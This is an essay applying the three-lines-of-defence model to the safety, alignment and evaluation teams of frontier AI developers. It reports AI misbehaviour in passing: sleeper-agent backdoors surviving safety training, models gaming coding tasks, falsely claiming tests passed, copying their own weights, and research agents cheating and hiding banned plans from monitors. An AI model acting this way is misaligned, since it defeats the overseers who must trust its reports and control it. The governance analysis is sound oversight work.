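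In the simplest arrangement, the research lead owns a model from the first day of training, under the head of research, and the company treats internal use as a launch. Before the 300 engineers get access, a named manager, probably the head of the team that supplies internal software, becomes the model's product manager and accepts the risk in writing. If nobody will take the job, the model stays with the head of research, who can refuse access. Whoever connects a model to tools or a network is responsible for the consequences, even during a test. Under the EU code, a developer has to protect a model until it publishes the parameters or securely deletes them. Ownership should last as long, because thieves can still steal a model that nobody uses.

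### What developers have published about risk owners

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is an instructive case because it has published four versions of its framework, and risk owners appear in all of them. In xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), dated February, the company said that it intended to designate risk owners, for instance one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyber risks and loss of control. That was a plan, and xAI named nobody, but a reader could at least count the posts.

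By August, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) had dropped the three areas, and the company said only that it would "integrate the approach of designating risk owners". Under the December 31 version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the owners would watch for critical incidents, which is ordinary first-line work, and also carry out periodic audits to enforce the framework. The audits are self-review, since the owner of the cyber risk, for example, would be checking their own compliance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) reduces risk governance to "who does what" and "who verifies how it is done", and xAI gave both roles to the risk owners.

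xAI corrected this in the version that took effect on June 30, 2026, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). The owners no longer audit, and legal and compliance reviews check whether the risk management functions follow the framework. The company still names no owner and no area. It commits to developing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, without identifying who judges.

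xAI's commitments on internal use have a similar history, and none of them identifies whom the 300 engineers should contact. In the February draft, xAI promised adequate safeguards before broad internal or external deployment. In the December version, it promised to review catastrophic risks, such as a model evading oversight, before an "extensive rollout" inside the company. In the 2026 version, one possible trigger for a new evaluation is a change in how xAI uses the model in its own systems that materially raises the risk.

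xAI's grade for clearly defined risk owners fell during 2025. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), part of the nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, gave xAI 75%, against 25% for Anthropic, 10% each for OpenAI and Meta, and 0% for Google DeepMind. In December, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded twelve developers on a very similar scheme, gave xAI 25%. The drop is consistent with the removal of the three areas, but the second set of graders may have been stricter, and 75% seems generous for an intention in a draft. Both assessments graded documents, so a company with clear risk owners but a vague framework would score badly.

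Microsoft was the only one of the twelve companies to designate risk owners explicitly. It delegates authority over risk management to senior executives, and scored 75% on this measure. Seven companies scored 10% or less, but ten scored at least 50% for their protocols on whether to develop or deploy a model. Most of these companies have therefore documented how they decide whether to launch a model, but not who is responsible for its risks before and after launch.

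### Security: running the defences and checking them

Most of a security team's work is first line, because its staff run the defences. At a frontier developer, those defences also have to work against the company's own models. The EU code defines insider threats to include hostile operations by both employees and AI models, including a model copying its own weights out of the company.

The second-line part of the work is smaller. It consists of deciding which attackers the company must be able to keep out, turning that decision into rules for research and engineering, and checking whether the defences meet them. xAI's 2026 framework includes both first-line and second-line work. The company maintains a "Security Goal", a document that identifies the attackers it is defending against, and reviews it at least once a year. Writing that document is second-line work because it sets the standard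 that the first-line defences of encryption, access controls and real-time monitoring have to meet. xAI also cites SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which outside accountants examine whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Those accountants provide external assurance and are not part of any of the company's three lines.

Security professionals have long disagreed about whether the chief information security officer (CISO), who heads the security team, belongs in the first or second line. The IIA's 2013 version put security in the second line, while Marks counts much of its work as first line. Each view fits some CISOs. A CISO who writes the rules for servers that other departments run, and who can object when the head of technology cuts corners, looks like a second-line officer. A CISO whose own staff run the access system, monitoring and emergency response is doing first-line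 work, so she can't also independently judge whether those safeguards work.

Some companies could settle the argument by splitting the job, with security operations in the first line and a separate group for security risk in the second. This is hard where good security engineers are scarce, and the two groups may disagree over who decides during a break-in. A company could instead keep the CISO's department whole, count it as first line and put a few security specialists in the risk office to test its work. This seems the better choice for a frontier developer, because one person should be able to cut off access to the weights at any hour without negotiating. The CISO's staff would still draft many of the detailed rules, but the risk office would agree to the overall standard.

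An internal red team that reports to the CISO is useful, but it does not provide independent assurance because the CISO is responsible for the defences it tests. It is the security equivalent of a risk team embedded in a bank's business unit.

The UK government takes no position on which line the CISO belongs in. The one-page summary of its *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* asks boards to agree who at senior level owns cyber security risks, define how much cyber risk they will accept, and gain assurance that the company has integrated those risks into its wider risk management and internal controls. A board can do all of this with the CISO in the first or second line, as long as the assurance comes from someone other than the risk owner.

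The CISO's title alone shouldn't determine who approves security exceptions. Suppose a researcher wants to copy model weights to a less protected cluster because the secure one is full. If the CISO approves, she accepts a risk to speed up an experiment she gains nothing from. It would be better for the head of research, who wants the result, to sign for the exception after hearing the CISO's advice, and for the CISO to be able to refuse. The CISO should own failures in the defences, such as a misconfigured access system, because she controls them.

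The same split applies to personnel rules. *AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes an overseeing board, which could require staff to pass background checks or hold security clearances before they use an unreleased model. Deciding on that requirement is standard-setting, while carrying out the checks and issuing the passes is part of running the defences.

Published frameworks cover security measures in more detail than who tests them. In the December 2025 grading, Amazon scored 74% for its security measures, which it described in nearly three pages that went down to the encryption standards, while xAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored zero. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive process for outsiders to verify that the measures were sufficient, and each scored 25% for it.

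### Trust and safety: enforcing the rules and judging the enforcement

Trust and safety staff spend most of their time running safeguards, from operating filters to hearing appeals from users who dispute the company's decisions. This is first-line work. Vetting customers for special treatment is also first-line work, because whoever decides that a customer is trustworthy enough is accepting a risk. In August 2025, for example, xAI reserved the right to let its models answer otherwise restricted requests from some highly trusted users, such as outside safety auditors or large enterprise customers.

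Writing the rules that reviewers apply and checking the results is second-line work if the people who do it don't also handle the cases. xAI's 2025 frameworks contained a rule of this kind: the company would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted biology and chemistry questions on an internal test developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. If the staff who train the filters choose the threshold, such as 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 100, they are setting the standard for their own work.

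Many of these teams check their own decisions, and they should. For example, a manager may have another reviewer reread fifty of last week's thousand account closures. This is first-line quality control, because that reviewer works for the same manager and has the same targets. Such checks also tend to miss dangerous accounts that stayed open, because nobody complains about them. Users do complain when the company wrongly closes their accounts, so managers hear about those mistakes and sample closures to reduce them. A second-line reviewer should therefore spend much of her time on accounts that the team looked at and left alone.

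The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires a separate function for this kind of work. Article 41, reproduced in the compliance firm Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it covers an AI developer only if the developer runs such a service. Each company must have a compliance function that is independent of its operational functions and has enough authority, standing and resources to monitor whether the company obeys the Act. *DSA Recital 99*, part of the Act's preamble, attributes the requirement to the complexity of the platforms' systems and the systemic risks they present to society.

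The head of the function must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the company's management body and may warn it of risks or breaches. The company can't remove the head without that body's prior approval, and it must give regulators the head's name and contact details. The compliance officers advise managers and employees on their obligations, monitor whether the company meets them, and deal with the authorities. Article 41 keeps the officers out of operational functions such as content moderation, where employees decide whether to take down a post.

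One of the officers' tasks is harder to place. They are responsible for "ensuring" that the company identifies and reports its systemic risks and takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. By Schuett's rule for lawyers, a team responsible for ensuring compliance belongs to the first line. But the Act requires the management body to approve the strategies for taking up, managing and mitigating the risks, and to review them at least once a year. The head's right to warn the management body doesn't reduce that body's responsibilities, and the officers can't accept a risk on the company's behalf. The sensible reading is that the officers must make sure somebody does the work and report when nobody does, which is second-line work despite the word "ensuring".

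The compliance officers aren't third line either. They are part of the company's management, and they organise and supervise its part in the independent audit that the Act requires. Outside auditors carry out that audit, and its scope includes the company's compliance with Article 41. An AI developer that copied this arrangement for its trust and safety work would still need its own internal auditors, or someone equivalent, to tell the board whether the compliance officers were effective.

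Article 41 protects the head of compliance's job but has no rule about pay, whereas the OCC also has a bank's board or its risk committee approve the chief risk executive's pay. A head of compliance whose bonus depends on the platform's growth would have less reason to use the right to warn, so a developer designing its own version should adopt the OCC's stricter rule.

### Policy: usage rules, safety frameworks and government relations

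Staff with "policy" in their titles do three jobs that belong in different places.

Writing usage rules is second-line work. For example, a policy employee may write a rule that customers can't use a model to impersonate election officials, which the trust and safety team then enforces. She moves to the first line when she starts deciding individual customers' cases, as the biosecurity specialist did when she exempted a laboratory from the filter. Telling a customer that a rule doesn't apply to him is such a decision, while interpreting the rule for a colleague who asks is still advice.

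Safety frameworks, which set out a company's capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires, are also standards. Drafting and updating them is second-line work, with the chief executive or the board adopting the text. Using them isn't always second-line work, because some contain clauses that loosen the standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both had such clauses in 2025. Anthropic's clause allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if somebody else developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, on the reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Drafting that clause is policy work, but deciding that a rival has triggered it means accepting more risk, so that decision belongs to the executive who owns the model. The framework's author should advise on whether the conditions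 hold and is well placed to object if they don't.

Government relations belongs to none of the three lines, at least for risks that come from the models. Its lobbyists don't create those risks, run safeguards against them, or question the people who do. The IIA would probably count the team as first line, as it does human resources, because the team supports the business and has risks of its own, such as breaking lobbying rules. But a company that lists government relations staff among those who oversee model risk overstates its oversight.

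The policy team does some second-line work when it tells colleagues what a coming law will require. It can also distort the second line. If the person who writes the safety framework also argues to legislators that the framework makes regulation unnecessary, she has a reason to write one that is easy to comply with and pleasant to read. A small company may have only one person for both jobs, but it could at least have someone else check whether it has met the framework's commitments.

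### Legal and compliance

A lawyer's line depends on who makes the decision, so a lawyer who writes an opinion is second line and one who approves a launch is first line. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of its chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel. The December 2025 graders gave G42 90% for having a dedicated risk committee, far above any other company. The general counsel is first line there if the board approves launches and second line if it only advises on them. If the board approves launches, its four members are making business decisions even though their titles suggest oversight, and someone outside the board has to challenge them. G42 would also have to explain what the heads of research and product are still responsible for.

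Lawyers are also limited as a second line because they are trained to focus on the company's exposure from lawsuits, fines and contracts, and a model can seriously harm the public without creating much of that exposure. Schuett similarly criticizes the existing risk management teams at big technology companies for focusing mostly on business risks. Legal review of a launch therefore cannot replace review by people who understand biology or computer security.

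Compliance officers who monitor whether other teams follow the law or the company's own framework belong to the second line. The reviews in xAI's 2026 framework are an example of second-line work, as long as the reviewers don't answer to the risk owners whose work they review.

The EU AI Office assigns the response to serious incidents to the risk owners, but companies can easily give incident reporting to the wrong team because lawyers usually draft the reports. Under the Office's code, a developer must send a first report within two days of learning that its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. The model's owner must find out what happened and is accountable for what the company reports. The legal team can advise on the wording and on whether the company must report, and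 compliance staff can track the deadlines. If lawyers take over the investigation, the people who could fix the model may not learn what went wrong until the report is sent.

### The teams in one table

The table sorts work by activity, so most teams appear more than once. It assumes a company large enough to have a separate risk office.

| Team | Activity | Line | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|---|
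| Research | Choose the data and methods and train a model | First | Creates the risk |
| Research | Look after a model until another named owner accepts it | First | Owns the risk before release |
| Internal software | Give staff access to an unreleased model | First | Accepts the risk of internal use |
| Product | Launch a model or connect it to other software | First | Creates and accepts the risk |
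| Security | Run encryption, access controls and monitoring | First | Operates the safeguards |
| Security | Attack the company's own defences | First | Reports to the head of those defences |
| Risk office | Agree the security standard and test the defences against it | Second | Runs none of the defences |
| Trust and safety | Run filters, investigate accounts and close them | First | Operates the safeguards |
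| Trust and safety | Re-read a sample of its own decisions | First | Checks its own work |
| Risk office or compliance | Sample accounts that the team closed or left open | Second | Questions the results but decides no cases |
| Policy | Write the usage rules | Second | Sets a standard that others enforce |
| Policy | Exempt a customer from a rule | First | Accepts a risk |
| Policy | Draft and update the safety framework | Second | Sets a standard that others adopt |
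| Policy | Lobby legislators | None | Neither creates, limits nor questions model risk |
| Legal | Advise on a launch or an incident report | Second | Has no power to decide |
| Legal | Approve a launch | First | Accepts the risk |
| Compliance | Monitor whether teams follow the law and the framework | Second | Checks work that others own |

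## Placing alignment teams

Most of the teams placed so far do one main kind of work and occasionally do another, but alignment researchers constantly switch between kinds of work that don't all belong in the same line. In a single week, one researcher may change how the company trains its next model, test whether the current one lies, point out a flaw in a colleague's argument that the model is safe, and work on a problem that won't matter until models are much more capable.

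### Four kinds of alignment work

Developing training methods for the model the company sells is first-line work. A researcher who designs a reward that teaches a model to admit uncertainty is building both part of the product and one of its safeguards. This work can also create risk. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback to be as helpful as possible, but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field and gave names and reasons. Nobody claims that OpenAI meant to release that version, but the alignment training that produced it had worked as designed.

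Assessing whether a model is misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developer's intentions, looks like second-line work if the assessor can send the model's makers back to fix it and is neither one of them nor working for the manager responsible for the training. Otherwise it is first-line quality control. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on how to align the first systems with human-expert abilities, describes a procedure that closely connects building and assessing. The developer trains a model, audits it several times along the way, looks for the cause of any warning sign, rewinds the training and tries again. Anthropic did a small version of this with Claude 3.7. It found signs in partly trained versions that the model was gaming coding tasks, and reduced the problem by adjusting the training. The procedure doesn't require the same people to audit and retrain the model,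 though that is convenient.

Trying to refute colleagues' safety claims is the clearest case of second-line work. If a research lead writes that a model is safe to release because it showed no deception in 400 test conversations, a colleague could train a second model to deceive and check whether the same conversations expose it. *Putting up Bumpers* recommends a similar exercise, in which researchers who know all the company's tests try to produce a misaligned model that passes every one. If they succeed, the tests are not good enough. The company learns less if they fail, because there are many possible misaligned models that they didn't think of.

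Research on future systems, such as how people could supervise a model that reasons better than they do, doesn't fit any of the three lines. There is no product yet, so there is no risk owner to question.

### The case for the first line

Alignment researchers do first-line work because they build safeguards, including some of the most important ones a developer has. Guest and colleagues point out that alignment techniques often both reduce large-scale risks and make a system more useful, since a model that does what its developer intends is more valuable to the developer. For example, the human feedback that teaches a chatbot to refuse a request for nerve agent recipes also teaches it to summarise a contract the way the customer wanted. Because this work raises sales, it is hard to describe an alignment team as a check on the people who want to sell the product.

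Having one team both audit and retrain a model also has practical advantages. The people who trained the model are likely to understand why it started lying, and a team that does both jobs can act on a bad audit result the same day.

These arguments settle where work on training methods belongs, but not where assessments belong. One difficulty is what Guest and colleagues call the "dangerous valley". Alignment work may make a system safe enough that the developer gains by deploying it, but not safe enough for the deployment to benefit society. A manager who wants a launch will consider the team's work a success once the system reaches that point.

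The other difficulty comes from repeating the loop. Suppose a company uses two audits that each miss a misaligned model one time in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both then miss it one time in 100. If the company retrains five times and the model is still misaligned after each attempt, there is about a 5% chance that it passes at least once. With six such audits, the chance of passing falls to one in a million per attempt, or about one in a thousand over a thousand attempts. *Putting up Bumpers* argues, without a calculation, that a developer with excellent and varied tests might plausibly run the loop thousands of times without much harm, but that with only two or three tests, a handful of attempts could be too many.

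The calculation is valid only if the audits' mistakes are unrelated. Six audits designed by people who share a manager and a theory of how models go wrong will probably miss many of the same problems. That is a good reason to have somebody outside the training group design at least some of them, even if everyone in the group is honest and careful.

### The case for the second line

The best argument for placing alignment teams in the second line is that few other people could do the job. An alignment researcher has some chance of finding out whether a new training method has stopped a model from deceiving people or only taught it to deceive them less obviously, which a compliance officer can't do.

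Schuett's proposal appears to support placing alignment teams in the second line. He wants the second line to supply expertise that the first line lacks, and his examples of technical expertise are knowing how to evaluate dangerous model capabilities and how to develop more truthful language models. He also mentions best practices for attacking safety filters. Nearly all the people with these skills work on technical safety.

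But he thinks that, in general, AI companies "should arguably avoid" assigning their teams second-line duties. The teams could take these on, but they rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management. A company that gives them these duties anyway should account for this, for example by running workshops to make the teams aware of their wider responsibility. A medium-sized laboratory without a risk team could set one up, or give risk-support tasks to one or more people in other teams.

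That last option partly reconciles his list of skills with his verdict. The second line needs people who know how to make a model truthful, but it doesn't need their whole team. A company could move three researchers from an alignment team of twenty into the risk office and leave the rest where they are.

Schuett's reason is weaker than his conclusion. How a team sees itself can change when its employer changes the job, which is presumably why he suggests workshops. He also offers no survey to show how common the attitude is. The risk of self-review is a stronger reason. If a company declared its whole alignment team second line, the team would have to challenge training methods its own members designed. One of Schuett's examples has this problem, because a second-line specialist who helps develop a more truthful model can't then be the one to question whether it is truthful.

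Avoiding self-review is hard when expertise is scarce, because the person who best understands a method is often the person who invented it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has many more exciting research directions than people to pursue them, and that this shortage limits progress. When a company assigns researchers to challenge their colleagues' work, it takes them away from pursuing those directions.

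A company can reduce the conflict of interest by having researchers review methods they didn't develop. For example, a specialist in interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) could review a colleague's method for training models to be honest. But the same manager is responsible for both researchers' work, and if her report goes only to him, he decides whether to act on criticism of his own department. The report should also go to someone above him or in the risk office. The researchers may also go easy on each other if they expect to trade roles in a later review.

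Alignment researchers often feel obliged to object, and some have a formal duty to do so. They belong in the second line only if they have that formal duty and someone is required to respond to their objections.

### Leaving long-range research outside the lines

A company that counts its long-range researchers as second line will overstate its oversight. It might tell its board that 60 people work on safety when only four of them could examine next month's launch. Leaving out the other 56 gives the board a more accurate count. It also protects their research, because if they were formally second line, a risk executive under pressure could justifiably pull them off a three-year project to review a release.

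Long-range work can start to matter for current models without anyone planning it. Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, gives an example in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (2024). In the "sleeper agents" project, researchers deliberately built models to insert vulnerabilities into code when they believed it was the following year. Further training to make the models helpful, honest and harmless failed to remove this behaviour. The project concerned a hypothetical danger, but its result undermined any claim that safety training would remove such behaviour from a current model.

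A company needs a rule for when long-range research becomes second-line work. One reasonable rule is that it does so when a researcher finds evidence against a safeguard in use. She then sends the evidence to the safeguard's owner, who must reply in writing. A researcher whose method goes into a shipped model moves to the first line for that method.

Some long-range experiments also create risks. Whoever trains a deceptive model to study it is the risk owner for that model and must make sure it can't reach the internet or end up in a product. The experiment is therefore first-line work, even though nobody will sell the result.

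### Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team started with three people. Its mission is to attack the company's alignment techniques and evaluations and to show by experiment how they could fail. Hubinger calls it a "second line of defense" behind the people who run evaluations and build safeguards.

When Hubinger gave his account in October 2024, his team's formal role came from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. Anthropic wrote a capabilities report whenever it ran new evaluations, and a safeguards report when the results called for protections. The policy required the company to ask internal teams for feedback on both reports before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made final decisions. Hubinger's team was responsible for this review, looking for flaws in the reports and giving its opinion on what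 might go wrong.

The stress-testing team's best-documented review is of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), which argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 taking harmful actions of its own that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Four people wrote the report. Hubinger and Daniel Ziegler reviewed it internally, and METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed it externally. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the stress-testing team had all the information the four writers had, checked the facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. Both the internal and external reviewers agreed with the overall level of risk but doubted some of the report's arguments and evidence.

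Bowman and colleagues say that drafting the report and working with the reviewers led them to revise their account of the threats substantially, and supported changes to training meant to make the model's written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. They rejected some criticisms and published before settling every disagreement. Anthropic also released the reviews, so readers could judge the disagreements for themselves.

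The exercise is weak evidence of whether the team could stop a launch, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and published the report five months later, in October. Anthropic (2025) also noted that its policy didn't yet depend on the report, since the model had not crossed the relevant capability threshold. The review could still affect later releases. The report extended its conclusion to future models within a specified scope, so an error might have carried over to them (METR, 2025).

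The team's reviews are second-line work by the four questions used earlier, because the reviewers question a claim and the executives who receive the criticism decide what to do. Bowman calls the team independent, which is fair in that its members didn't write the report, but they are still employees within management and can't give the board assurance. The team's research is harder to place. The team builds deliberately misaligned models, which Hubinger sees as test cases for judging whether a safety argument is good enough. If a future report relied on one of those models as evidence, the team would be reviewing its own work, and METR or somebody else would have to review that part instead.

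Hubinger says whom his reviews inform, but not which manager sets his team's goals and pay. If that manager is also responsible for the training methods under review, the reviews are less independent than they appear.

The team was still reviewing in 2026, when Anthropic gave it the full text of the February report on Claude Opus 4.6, including the parts withheld from the public. Anthropic did the same with a later report under the third version of its policy, and said it would ask internal and external reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. METR also received a draft of the team's review of the Opus 4.6 report and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). Sharing the draft helps outsiders see what insiders are worried about, but it makes agreement between the two reviews slightly less reassuring, because METR had read the team's conclusions.

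The internal review matters most when there is no external one. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request external review of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary, says the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report and urges it to request one next time.

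### When AI agents do the research

If AI agents can do alignment research, expertise may become less scarce. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, tested whether they can. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix in small, openly available models. The problems included deception, flattery and revealing private information. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, trained the small model for about half an hour, and saw the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks.

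The researchers withheld a further benchmark from the agents to test whether the improvements were real. On it, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten problems, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 proposals from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten problems. The best agent method beat the best human proposal on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

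The comparison favours the agents in two ways, both of which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, and each agent score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception and the humans closed 20%, but the human figure is the average of their proposals. Against the best human proposal, the agents' lead was 20%, which is still impressive for agents that cost $4 an hour.

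Chen and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, in which Claude Sonnet 5 corrected an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, this had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

Research of this kind is first-line work, even when agents do it, because it produces training methods for a model. An agent can't answer for a decision, so the risk owner would be whoever started the agents and accepted the method they found. That job is harder than supervising 20 colleagues, because the agents in the study produced 1,601 methods, more than anyone could check by rerunning them. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by requiring each agent to write its short paper before training began and freezing the text, so that the agent couldn't invent a justification once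 it knew the score. Internal auditors would find such a record useful for human research too.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. Choosing a benchmark sets a standard for what counts as fixed. If agents take over much of the searching, more of the remaining human work will therefore look like second-line work. But it will be second-line work only if the people who choose the benchmarks are not also running the agents and hoping for a good score.

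The study illustrates why the choice matters. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their samples were small enough that a drop of less than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues disclose this. At a company about to sell the model, someone outside the training group should decide whether to accept such a drop or run a larger test.

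Agents also bring a new form of self-review. In the study, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, and another copy of it checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and graded the open-ended audits of the small models. The copies have no career or bonus to protect, but they may share blind spots, as auditors with the same training might. The public benchmarks are a partial safeguard because other researchers wrote them and some used fixed scoring rules.

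The monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent simply retrained the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In eight, it tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from cheating. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors caught, but a company could estimate the real share by planting known cheats among the transcripts. If the monitors caught 45 of 50 planted cases, the estimated total would be about 43, assuming that the agents' own cheating was no harder to spot than the planted cheating. That assumption may not hold for long. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because Opus 4.8 tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning, but it warns that future models might not.

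Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) considers the more worrying possibility that AI systems able to automate AI research might also do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments, and be capable of manipulating it. In that case, the policy recommends that developers treat much of the key evidence as possibly suspect. There is little sign of such manipulation so far. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a report from the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. This evidence is useful because it comes from outside the developers, but it covers only those four models.

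To challenge a safety report that agents helped write, a team like Hubinger's would have to test the agents as well as the argument. It could use agents for some of this work, preferably from a different developer, but people would still need to read a sample of the transcripts.

### One team of 20, arranged three ways

A hypothetical company has 20 alignment researchers and a major launch every three months. In each of the three arrangements below, four of them do long-range research and stay outside the lines of defense. The arrangements differ in what the other 16 do and whom they report to.

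| Arrangement | The 16 other researchers | Who challenges the training group | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first line, with an outside reviewer | 11 develop training methods and 5 assess models, all under the head of research | Three people from an outside organisation, for six weeks before each launch | Nobody inside the company has a duty to object between reviews |
| Split by role | 10 develop and test training methods under the head of research; 6 assess models and attack safety claims in the risk office | The 6 in the risk office | Fewer people to build safeguards, and slower feedback |
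| Embedded risk team | 11 develop training methods and 5 challenge them, all under the head of research | The 5, who report to the executive they are challenging | Independence |

Suppose the company's coding model sometimes falsely reports that its code has passed a test. The training group develops a fix that cuts the rate of false reports from 8% to 1% on the group's own tests. On different tasks, the rate is still 6%, because the fix works mainly in situations that resemble the training.

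Under the first arrangement, the five assessors work alongside the training group and use similar tasks, so they also get 1%. The outside reviewers may find the problem if they write new tasks, but they have six weeks to examine the entire model and may never look at this fix. If they do find the problem, it will probably be near the end of the review, when the launch date is close. Bowman reports that METR's review was difficult to set up, and that it took several attempts to work out what the reviewers should ask for and how to give it to them. The company benefits from keeping all 20 people on its own work, but an outside reviewer provides external assurance and doesn't fill the second line. The risk office would need at least one person who understands the review well enough to press the head of research about it.

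If the company splits the team by role, the six researchers in the risk office write their own tasks and measure 6%. The head of research must reply, and if he wants to launch anyway, the dispute goes to the chief executive. Of the three arrangements, only this one requires someone with the right skills to check and someone with authority to respond. However, the training group learns of the problem later than it would from a neighbour, and it has one person fewer than under the other two arrangements. The reviewers may also lose their skills if they stop building things. Rotation would help, but if two of the six have recently come from the training group, only four are free to review its latest fix, which is enough for one review at a time but not two.

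An embedded risk team would probably find the problem first, because its five members sit in the training group's meetings, know which tasks the group used, and could have a result within days. The fix would also improve sooner. But if the head of research decides that 6% is good enough, nobody outside his department has to be told.

For a team of 20, splitting by role is the best of the three options. The company could add an outside reviewer for its most capable models and ask two of the ten people in the training group to act as embedded testers, so that the group catches some mistakes before the risk office does. A team of five is too small to split, because the company could easily ignore a lone reviewer and would have no one to replace them. A team that small would do better with an outside reviewer, as long as the review also goes to someone who doesn't work for the head of research.

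Staff numbers could change if agents take over much of the search for training methods. The company might then need only seven people in the training group, to run the agents and answer for what they produce, and could move the other three to the risk office. There they would choose benchmarks, plant false cheats and read transcripts. They might not want to, since many researchers would rather invent a method than spend the year checking someone else's. A company that pays and promotes only the inventors will struggle to staff its risk office.

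## Placing evaluations teams

A test of a dangerous ability can be first-line, second-line or third-line work, depending on its purpose and who acts on the result. Evaluations teams can therefore be hard to place, although they seem easier to place than alignment teams because they measure models rather than build them.

Schuett's proposal gives evaluations a role in all three lines. In the 2025 version, the first line estimates how likely and how serious each risk is, and evaluations of dangerous abilities can inform those estimates. The second line supplies expertise, including knowledge of how to carry out the evaluations. The third line may engage a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, to check whether the other two lines identified every relevant risk. Schuett's 2022 example is a group of outside experts whom OpenAI asked to look for ways to misuse its image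 generator, DALL·E 2, before release. He doesn't discuss who at OpenAI chose the experts or received their findings. If the people launching DALL·E 2 did, the exercise was first-line testing carried out by outsiders.

*From Principles to Rules* (2024) cites a survey of 51 experts in AI safety and governance, 98% of whom agreed that laboratories trying to build human-level AI should evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities. This does not settle who inside the laboratory should run the evaluations.

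### Three uses of the same test

Suppose a company has 400 test problems in which a model must work out why a laboratory experiment failed. A model that solves many of them could help a novice who is stuck, including one trying to make something dangerous.

The training group might run the problems twice a week on a partly trained model to see whether a change in the data has altered its abilities. This is first-line work because the people who run the test also act on the result. They need a quick answer more than an independent one, and a wrong score wastes a few days of computing.

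The company might also use the problems to decide whether the finished model has reached a capability threshold. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the developers' industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, defines such assessments as procedures for determining whether a model could increase risks to public safety. The result goes to an executive who chooses between launching with the ordinary safeguards and paying for stronger ones. The testing is second-line work if the testers don't report to that executive and the executive has to answer their findings.

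Someone also has to check whether the company tested properly. An internal auditor might ask whether the testers examined the released version, whether they set the pass mark before seeing any scores, and whether they stopped as soon as they had a convenient result. The risk office should ask the same questions, but only the auditor can give the board an independent answer.

The training group and the people testing for the threshold can't share one set of problems for long. If researchers see the score on a set of 400 problems twice a week and adjust the training in response, the model adapts to those problems. If the problems test a dangerous ability, the model could learn to fail on them while still being able to solve slightly different ones. The people testing for the threshold therefore need problems the training group has never seen.

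Testers also need to know what they are allowed to conclude. If they declare that a model has reached the threshold, they make the launch harder, which is similar to a veto, and they accept no risk. If they declare that it hasn't, and the model launches with ordinary safeguards on their word alone, they have accepted the risk of being wrong. It is better for the testers to report the score and how much effort they put into the tests, and for the model's owner to sign any statement that the model is below the threshold.

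### Development and assurance evaluations at Google DeepMind

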